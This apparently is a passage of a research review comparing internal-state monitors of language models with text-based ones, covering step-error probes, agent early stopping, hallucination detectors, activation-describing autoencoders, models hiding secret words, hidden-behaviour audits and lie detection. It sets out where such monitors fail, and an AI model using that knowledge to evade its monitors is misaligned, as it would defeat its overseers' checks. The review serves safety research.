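Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean logic, beat the strongest baseline, and two were below chance. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns in the graph. If so, a monitor needs labelled errors from every kind of task it monitors.

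Even the classifier with the best result would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flagged 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so it would raise about 32 false alarms for every error it caught.

The comparison also doesn't include a method that reads what the model wrote and checks whether it is right. The methods that Zhao and colleagues call black-box use the final logits. For the correctness labels in arithmetic and Boolean logic, a larger language model read the steps and a program checked the model's simplified expressions, and the researchers kept only the cases where the two agreed. For GSM8K, the labels came from the larger language model alone. The labels therefore came from reading text, with the correct answer supplied, and a good reader could presumably have found most of the errors without a graph.

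Internal readings have a better chance of adding to what the text shows before a step is written. In an additional experiment, the researchers computed the graph at the end of the previous step, and the AUROC was still 0.86 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Boolean logic and 0.70 on GSM8K. Nobody can check the step by reading it at that point, but a text reader could still estimate the risk of an error from the problem. For example, the model's final accuracy on arithmetic fell from 95% for expressions with three operators to 53% for those with ten. In the main setting, the classifier kept its advantage at each level of difficulty tested, but the researchers do not report this check for the earlier graphs.

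The graph's shape mattered less than the paper's title might suggest. Removing the measures of its connections lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883.

Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This links an internal reading to the choice of operation, which is part of a procedure. But it is a selected case, and a feature in the last layer may simply have made the model likely to write "Multiply". The mistaken multiplication was also visible in the text.

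### Stopping failing agent runs early

An observer who must act before a task ends can't wait for the text to reveal the outcome. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents, language models that work through a task in rounds of actions and feedback. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following recipes. In WebShop, it searches for a product that matches a request and buys it.

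Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each combination of the two environments and three models. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimated the risk of failure from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. The system stopped the run if this estimate was above a threshold. They chose the thresholds so that about 95% of the runs that would have succeeded passed all six checks.

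They compared the probe with a classifier that used five cheap features: the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average for earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the preceding text, and the number of earlier rounds whose feedback contained words such as "error". The table shows the share of generated tokens that each method saved by stopping runs, in the two settings where the probe had the clearest advantage:

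| Setting | Cheap features | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.9% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 24.8% | 42.2% | 45.0% |

Adding the probe to the easily computed features helped a great deal, but those features gave no clear gain over the probe alone, since the combined results varied by 12 to 16 points (one standard deviation) between random splits of the data. In the other four settings, the combination saved between 14% and 27% of tokens. The researchers did not measure savings in time or money.

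This is the strongest result among these studies that compare performance with and without internal readings, but the low-compute text features are a poor substitute for reading the text. They don't include the task or the agent's actions, so they can't show whether the agent searched for the wrong product. A language model that read the whole run might do much better, but it would also use more computation, which matters when the purpose is to save it.

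Ruan and colleagues obtained the hidden states by feeding the recorded runs back through the model, so the probe's gain is in usable information. Part of its signal may have been an estimate of the task's difficulty. In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. The researchers tested the probes on tasks outside the training data, but this does not rule out difficulty as an explanation, because a long recipe may look difficult even if it is new. TextCraft has eight runs per task, so one could compare successful and failed runs of the same task. If the probe still distinguished them after one round, difficulty could not be the whole explanation.

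The probes may also need retraining for each environment. Ruan and colleagues retrained them for a third environment, ALFWorld, where the method saved 10.7% of the tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 1 to 4% for Qwen3-1.7B. They did not test whether a probe trained in one environment works in another.

### Hallucination detectors on new tasks

Researchers have tested transfer more often for detectors of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. The results vary widely. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors were close to random outside the data they were trained on. The paper suggests that the detectors had learned clues specific to a task or dataset. *PARALLAX* (2026) notes that surface artifacts, which can serve as such clues, are pervasive in popular datasets.

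Other detectors do transfer to some extent. *ICR Probe* (2025), which combines attention scores with the direction in which each layer changes the hidden state, reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on datasets not used in training, better than two earlier probes. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a probe trained on trivia questions, using a few neurons of Gemma 3 4B, scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on a set of general questions. All three datasets consist of questions and answers, so the probe transferred to new subjects more than to a new task.

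For some kinds of task, the detectors fail even when they are trained and tested on the same domain. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average same-domain AUROC of 0.783 across six domains, but an average of only 0.585 for finding security flaws in code. The study suggests that this task depends on reasoning about what a program does, whereas the others depend more on recalling facts. If so, "hallucination" covers several kinds of mistake that need not share an internal signal.

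It is also doubtful that these detectors need the internal states of the model that made the mistake. *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds finished answers to a separate observer model and trains a probe on the observer's hidden states. This detector receives only the text, so it is a text reader, though far more capable than a word counter. Probes trained this way scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another dataset. The study did not run the same test with the original model's states, so it does not show how much they would add.

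*Grounding Probes* also shows how a detector can score higher by recognising the task. Hallucinations were more common in some tasks than in others. The study's probe scored 0.894 when all the tasks were pooled, but averaged 0.859 when each task was scored separately. A comparison of monitors with and without internal readings should therefore include scores within each task, because a monitor's pooled score may partly reflect differences in how often each task produces hallucinations.

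### Descriptions of activations

*Natural language autoencoders* trains two models to produce an internal reading that a person can understand. The verbaliser describes a hidden state in English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the hidden state from that description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered vector points in nearly the same direction as the original. It does not require the description to rule out a similar but false one.

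Denamganaï tested whether this omission matters, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it processed real conversations. For each state, Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own description as the true account and compared it with up to eight rival accounts. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the account's score was the cosine between that vector and the real hidden state. The result is the share of rivals that the true account outscored, so guessing would give 50%.

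The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one false claim (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%, over 35 conversations). In one of these copies, the only change was that the user's question was about copyright instead of trademark.

The small change in wording explains much of this failure. A single false claim raised the reconstructor's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees. A human reader would probably do no better, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and had the real hidden state to compare with.

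The test assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is questionable. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which a language model judged only 7.6% of a standard autoencoder's claims plausible. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder to start from implausible descriptions. It reconstructed hidden states almost as well, although the judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate.

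All the false claims in the line-ups were about the conversation, such as what the user had asked. Denamganaï distinguishes these from claims about the model's processing, such as what it is planning, which the experiment did not test. The results show that the descriptions are unreliable even about details that a reader could check against the conversation, although Denamganaï did not test how well readers do this.

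The paper also argues more generally that if a monitor already has the transcript, internal readings can improve its judgments only on claims the transcript does not settle. Denamganaï finds this pattern in earlier work on deception, agents and hidden objectives, where internal access helped less than hoped whenever the transcript settled the answer. The principle holds for ideal readers, but a probe may still help a limited reader, as it did with high-stakes conversations.

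### When the text does not settle the answer

The weights, the prompt and the text together determine the internal states. An ideal reader therefore gains from seeing those states only if it lacks the weights, cannot see part of the prompt, or has to judge before the text is complete.

Models with secrets are a clear case of the first kind. Torrielli and colleagues used natural language autoencoders on twelve fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) but never say it. They compared models fine-tuned from the same original but with different secrets, at positions where all of them were processing the same text. The model's own word appeared in the autoencoders' descriptions at 12 to 25% of these positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Nobody could have told the models apart by reading that text, but a reader who also saw their replies might have guessed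 the word from the hints.

Questioning a model can make up for not seeing inside it. Denamganaï describes AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, in which tools that worked from the outside beat those that used internal states. Lie detection gives another reason for caution about internal readings. Kretschmar and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï also summarises, tested detectors on seven kinds of lie and found that all the detectors did worst when the transcript alone could not show the lie, which is when an observer would most need an internal reading.

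Internal readings may add more when the goal is to predict a model's own mistakes, because those mistakes depend on its weights. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tried to predict which unsafe items a safety classifier would miss. Probes on the classifier's internal states caught 29 to 81% of the missed items, compared with 7 to 56% for a separate text classifier that used short word sequences. The gap was at least 21.6 points in all six combinations of safety classifier and dataset. Comparing the probes with a language model trained on the same examples would have been a stronger test.

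Most of these gains seem to come from content that the text reader failed to extract, or from an estimate of whether the model will succeed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) is a clear example of missed content. It used probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, while classifiers based on word sequences or text embeddings reached about 62%. What a request calls for is a property of the request, regardless of what the model does with it. The secret words are also content, although the text reader had no way to find them.

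*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) labelled passages of written reasoning by the operation they perform, such as breaking a problem into parts. In all three models tested, probes on hidden states identified the operations better overall than word counts did. Word counts were slightly better at identifying when a model was breaking a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases for that operation. The other operations are also part of what the model wrote, so a reader that understood the passages might recognise them without a probe.
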